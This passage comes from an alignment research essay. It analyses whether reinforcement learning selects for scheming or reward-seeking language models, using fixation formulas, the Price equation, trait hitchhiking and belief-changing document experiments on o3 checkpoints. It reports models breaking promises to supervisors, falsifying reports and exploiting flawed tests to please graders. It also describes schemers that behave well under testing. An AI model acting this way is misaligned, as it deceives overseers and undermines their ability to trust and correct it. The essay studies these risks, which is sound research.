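Developers, however, don't run full-scale training 20 times. Reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam model ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors, or about 7 million processor-hours, and produced more than 100 million sampled answers. If a developer does only one such run, a 1% chance of a schemer stays at 1%, and the developer has no other finished runs to choose from.

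But a single run produces many checkpoints, and developers can train several post-training variants from one pretrained model. Jayadas and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten steps, up to 31 per run, and reported the best one. A full run cost them $120 to $140. Larger models cost far more to train, but short fine-tuning runs are still much cheaper than pretraining. If the pipeline has several stages, developers can compare candidates at each stage.

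These candidates are not independent, however. Suppose the pretraining run has a 1% chance of producing a schemer, and every model fine-tuned from it inherits the result. Twenty variants then have a 1% chance of including a schemer, instead of 18%, and if one is a schemer, all are. Selecting among them neither raises nor lowers the chance of ending up with a schemer. A comment on the post about misalignment detectors similarly suggests that alignment may be easy, so that most methods work, or hard, so that almost none do.

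Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are stable, which suggests that variants will often share much of their parent's behavior. But in the BERT experiments, 100 variants of one parent differed greatly in their use of a shortcut. The number of effectively independent candidates a developer has therefore depends on when a disposition forms. That number is close to the number of pretraining runs if the disposition forms in pretraining, but it could be in the dozens if the disposition forms late in reinforcement learning.

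Checkpoints from one run can also differ enough that it matters which one developers choose. In all seven of Schreiber and Goldstein's significant cases, an earlier checkpoint showed no significant misalignment, and by then the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task. Choosing that checkpoint removes the misalignment that the test detects. This selection worked because the misalignment showed in the models' answers. If a model became a schemer partway through training and kept behaving well on the test, its later checkpoints would score at least as well as the earlier ones, and developers who wanted the most capable model would choose a later one.

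## Whether reward is indifferent to strategic dispositions

Drift can turn an honest model into a schemer only if the two receive almost the same reward. If scheming receives slightly less reward, training pushes the model back towards honesty. If it receives more, the change is mainly due to reward rather than chance.

### Why the rewards might match or differ

Reward depends on a model's answers. A schemer gives the same answers as an honest model, and so earns the same reward, if it has the same abilities, knows exactly what its developers reward and never slips. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes a similar point about any model that correctly anticipates its grader, the process that scores its answers. More varied training tasks may not expose such a model, because it can anticipate the grader on the new tasks too.

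Real schemers would probably lose some reward by scheming. Reasoning about training makes answers longer, which lowers reward if developers penalize long answers or cut them off. Suppose a schemer spends 200 extra words on strategy in each answer, and this pushes one answer in 200 past the length limit. Its success rate is then up to half a percentage point lower. A schemer can also misjudge its situation, for instance by mistaking a training task for real use and acting on its own goals. Højmark and colleagues note that current frontier models make mistakes about whether a grader is present and what it rewards, but that further training typically reduces these errors. The reward lost to scheming may therefore shrink as training continues.

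A model that thinks about its grader may also get more reward than one that thinks only about the task, wherever the score differs from what the developers intended. Such a model can exploit incomplete tests in a coding task but has almost nothing to exploit in an arithmetic problem with an exact answer. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This is fairly direct evidence that attention to the grader increased reward, although steering can also harm a model's performance in other ways.

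Random mistakes by the grader shrink these differences but don't remove them. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the effect depends on J, the share of correct answers that the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. If it passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7, and a strategy that succeeds one percentage point less often passes 0.7 percentage points less often. Training still selects against the worse strategy, but more slowly. The difference disappears only when J is 0, where the grader does no better than chance.

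### How small a cost ends neutrality

Population geneticists have a formula for the chance that a variant eventually takes over a population. If a share p of the population carries the variant, it is

(1 − exp(−2Nsp)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

Here s is the variant's advantage per generation, so s = −0.01 means its carriers leave 1% fewer offspring than the others. N is the effective population size, which determines how strongly chance acts. As s approaches zero, the formula approaches p, the result for a neutral variant. The table gives the chance of takeover for N = 100 and a starting share of 5%.

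| Advantage s | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 4 in a billion |
| −0.01 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 63% |

A 1% disadvantage cuts the chance of a takeover to about a third of its neutral value, and a 10% disadvantage practically rules it out. Since N and s appear only as a product, smaller differences matter in larger populations. A 0.1% disadvantage with N = 10,000 has the same effect as a 10% disadvantage with N = 100.

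Training has no population, so N needs a substitute. In biology, the random change in a variant's share from one generation to the next has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, and its average change is sp(1 − p). Now suppose that a training step samples M answers and moves the share of a strategy a fraction η of the way towards its reward-weighted share in the sample. The random change then has a variance of about η²p(1 − p)/M, and the average change is ηsp(1 − p). Matching the two cases gives

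N = M/η

If a step uses 128 answers and η is 0.01, N is 12,800. A strategy that starts at 5% and earns 0.1% less than its rival has about 2 chances in 100 billion of taking over. Small steps average over many answers, which makes training sensitive to very small differences in reward. They also slow drift, so on the same assumptions a neutral strategy would need on the order of M/η² steps to take over, which is more than a million here.

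The formula is only an analogy. Organisms pass on their genes separately, while all of a model's answers come from the same parameters, so an update on one prompt can change the strategy on others. The formula also leaves out the softmax's extra push toward the more common strategy. And s is unlikely to stay constant, because a disposition may increase reward on some tasks and reduce it on others, and the reduction may shrink as the model improves. Still, the calculation shows that for the drift view to hold, "nearly equal reward" has to mean a difference well below 1/(2N), which is about 0.004% in this example.

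### Traits that spread because they accompany success

Training can favor a disposition even if the reward depends entirely on something else. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to a Soviet experiment in which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

The Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average level T, takes only a little algebra to derive. Write m for an answer's trait score and ω, as before, for the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The step may also change the score by Δm. The new average is E[ω(m + Δm)], so the change is

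ΔT = E[ωm] − E[m] + E[ωΔm]

The probabilities still add up to 1 after the step, so the average of ω is 1, and the first two terms equal the covariance of ω and m:

ΔT = Cov(ω, m) + E[ωΔm]

The covariance captures the shift of probability between answers. The last term captures changes in the trait score of the same answer. This term is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text, but it matters for internal traits, such as how strongly a concept is active in the network, because training can change how the concept is represented.

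Suppose that 20% of a model's answers contain reasoning about the grader, and that 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the others. One training step makes every successful answer 2% more likely and every failure about 2.2% less likely. The share of answers that contain reasoning about the grader then rises from 20% to about 20.07%, even if that reasoning caused none of the successes. For example, the model may reason about the grader mostly when it reasons at length, and longer reasoning may improve its answers. A disposition is neutral only if its covariance with ω is zero, which is a stronger condition than the reward function not depending on it.

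Soubki and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. Traits became more common if they tended to occur in high-quality answers and less common if they tended to occur in low-quality ones, although the reward never used the traits themselves.

Their arithmetic test on a small language model, with a user's suggestion in each prompt, gave a less uniform result. When the suggestions in training were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model learned to ignore wrong suggestions. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion, as did one of three when they were right half the time. A model trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the model was able to learn the arithmetic. Copying a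 suggestion that is right 90% of the time earns a lot of reward early on, before the model has learned to calculate. Yet one run in three didn't learn to copy even when suggestions were usually right, so chance seems to have affected which strategy the model learned.

A second test followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, so each answer's trait scores stayed fixed. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, those associated with wrong answers became less active, and unrelated ones stayed near their starting levels overall. Most of the change came in the first three to five steps. The equation's estimates of the change at each step had a correlation of 0.98 with direct measurements.

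These tests show that a limited number of sampled answers is enough to estimate the equation's terms. They could not have refuted the equation, because it is true by definition. The equation also cannot forecast a run, because computing ω requires the model from after the step. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a method of accounting.

### Forecasting which habits spread

A forecast has to predict ω from the reward. Reflection tried this while training its Beam model. Let π be the share of answers that show a behavior, and let g be the number of standard deviations by which those answers' rewards exceed the alternatives in the same group. The log-odds of the behavior, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), then change at about the rate

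dL/dt ≈ 2κη·g·π(1 − π)

The constant κη depends on the training recipe, and Reflection fitted it on a single completed run. The equation predicts that a behavior spreads if its g is positive and declines if its g is negative. If g is close to zero, the behavior stays at its starting share, since the equation has no term for chance.

The largest test applied the same reasoning to reward itself, predicting that it grows at a rate of κησ, where σ is the spread of rewards within a group. Across 318 training runs, these predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in each part of the reward. A simpler prediction, based only on how well the model could do with several attempts per prompt, correlated at 0.46.

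Reflection also used the equation, with measurements from before reinforcement learning, to correctly predict whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company used such forecasts to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. These are much easier cases than scheming, because a grader can see the formatting of an answer but not the motive behind it.

How common a behavior is at the start matters as well as its reward advantage. Beam rarely answered that it did not know, so Reflection first fine-tuned it on examples in which about two thirds of the answers were of this kind. Reinforcement learning could make such answers more common on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong only after this fine-tuning.

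Because g is measured in standard deviations, the same drop in success rate can make g more negative when failures are rare. Suppose an honest strategy succeeds 99% of the time and a rare scheming strategy 98%. With large groups, the scheming strategy's g is about −0.1. If both succeed about half the time, a gap of one percentage point gives a g of only −0.02.

Differences of this size are hard to measure. Reflection estimated g from a few dozen groups of scored answers. With 400 answers, half of which show the behavior, the standard error of g is about 0.1. Clearly detecting g = 0.01 would take around 160,000 answers. An advantage of that size can determine the outcome in the fixation formula, so a disposition that looks neutral in a test of 400 answers may still be under steady selection.

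### Growing attention to the grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for the growth of reward-seeking in a real training run. They used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model that wants to help its users and a model that wants a high score usually act alike, so the researchers changed what each checkpoint believed about its grader:

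1. Write synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite style.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on each set.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare their styles.

If the two copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model gives more weight to the grader than to users. The researchers used documents because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They repeated the procedure with OpenAI's leadership and EU law in place of users, and with conflicts that did not involve the grader.

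The checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over training, on average across 14 coding evaluations, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. Results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was strong on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and mixed on two other main evaluations.

They also ran a version that tested honesty, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

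| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The belief made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest.

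A rise within one run is consistent with selection for reward-seeking, but also with hitchhiking and, in principle, drift. The rise could also occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the change. Models that outside researchers had trained to exploit flawed tests provide some further support for selection. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

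The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Selection for attention to the grader may depend on the tasks, the amount of training and how often the model reasons about graders before training.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

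*Physics of RL* offers a reason why the tasks would matter. In its toy model, every answer either uses reward-seeking reasoning or relies on a local skill, meaning a habit that suits one particular task environment. Training changes how often the model takes each approach and how well each one works. Three features decide the outcome:

- The skill gap is the difference in success between the two approaches at the start.
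- Learnability is how quickly an approach improves when the model uses it.
- Transfer is how much progress in one environment carries over to others.

Both approaches can eventually reach perfect reward, so comparing finished models would show no difference in reward between them. But the approach that works better earlier gets more reinforcement, so the model uses it more and improves it further. By the time the two are equally good, the other may have almost disappeared. Selection can therefore favor a disposition even if it ends up no better than the alternative.

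With one environment, reward-seeking wins out over the local skill if it starts out more successful and the local skill does not catch up quickly, or if it learns much faster. Adding environments can favor reward-seeking, because a habit of working out what the grader wants may be useful in all of them. Suppose each environment adds 1 unit of push towards reward-seeking in that environment and 0.1 units in every other. With 100 environments, reward-seeking gets 10.9 units of push in each one, while a local skill that doesn't transfer gets 1.

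*Physics of RL* finds a roughly straight boundary when it plots the required number of environments against the starting probability of reward-seeking on log-log axes. For example, if reward-seeking needed 10 times as many environments to win when it started out 100 times rarer, it would need 100 times as many when it started out 10,000 times rarer. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures could help test the prediction that varied training favors reward-seeking.

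That prediction depends on reward-seeking having some advantage. The toy model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model succeed when it reasons about reward, an assumption *Physics of RL* itself calls unrealistic. The toy model also leaves out the drawbacks of extra reasoning. One reader objects that reward-seeking might depend on local skill. To satisfy a grader of mathematics problems, a model still has to solve them, and if it can do that, thinking about the grader only adds unnecessary reasoning.

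Another reader points out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments. So is a disposition to work out what the instructions mean and carry them out honestly. Varied training should favor this disposition too, and a model doesn't need a separate theory of the grader to have it. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage over it only where the grader rewards something other than what the instructions ask for. Fixing such graders removes that advantage, while adding more tasks with the same kind of flaw makes it more general.

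### From reward-seeking to scheming

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A simple game-playing agent that scores points in an unintended way is reward hacking, but it isn't seeking reward because it has no concept of reward. A model that considers writing code to fool the tests, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward even though it doesn't hack. A reward-seeker can therefore behave exactly as intended throughout training.

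Reward-seeking probably has no low-reward barrier to cross. In tests designed to bring it out, two checkpoints of the o3 run reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Chance does not have to assemble a strategy that is already this common, and training can reward it in small amounts, one task at a time. The incrementalism objection, that partly formed scheming earns no extra reward, has little force here because even a crude guess about what a test checks can help a model pass it.

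But none of these results shows scheming. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to protect another goal. Their method cannot distinguish the two, because both do what they believe the grader rewards. The late o3 checkpoint's broken promises are evidence of this shared behavior, and they can be explained without a long-term goal.

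The spread of reward-seeking could make scheming easier to reach. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, and a reward-seeker already does much of the reasoning about training that a schemer needs. It still lacks a goal that extends beyond the episode and the inference that reward serves that goal.

But reward-seeking could also remove the incentive to develop a scheming motive. If a model already earns all the reward it can get by attending to the grader, another motive for the same behavior adds no reward. The extra inference might slightly reduce reward, in which case selection would act against it. With N = 12,800, a disadvantage of only 0.1% would be enough to stop a rare scheming motive from taking over among reward-seekers. If the model rarely spelled out the inference, the disadvantage could be far smaller, and selection might no longer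 keep the motive rare. Drift would also be weaker in that case, since chance in sampling can favor only motives that leave some trace in the answers.

Researchers could extend the document method to this last step by using two sets of documents that describe the same grader preferences but different consequences of a high score. In one set, models that score well keep their goals and go into wide use. In the other, developers retrain or replace every model whatever its score. A model that wants reward for its own sake should pursue it equally in both cases, while a schemer should pursue it less when a high score no longer protects its goals.
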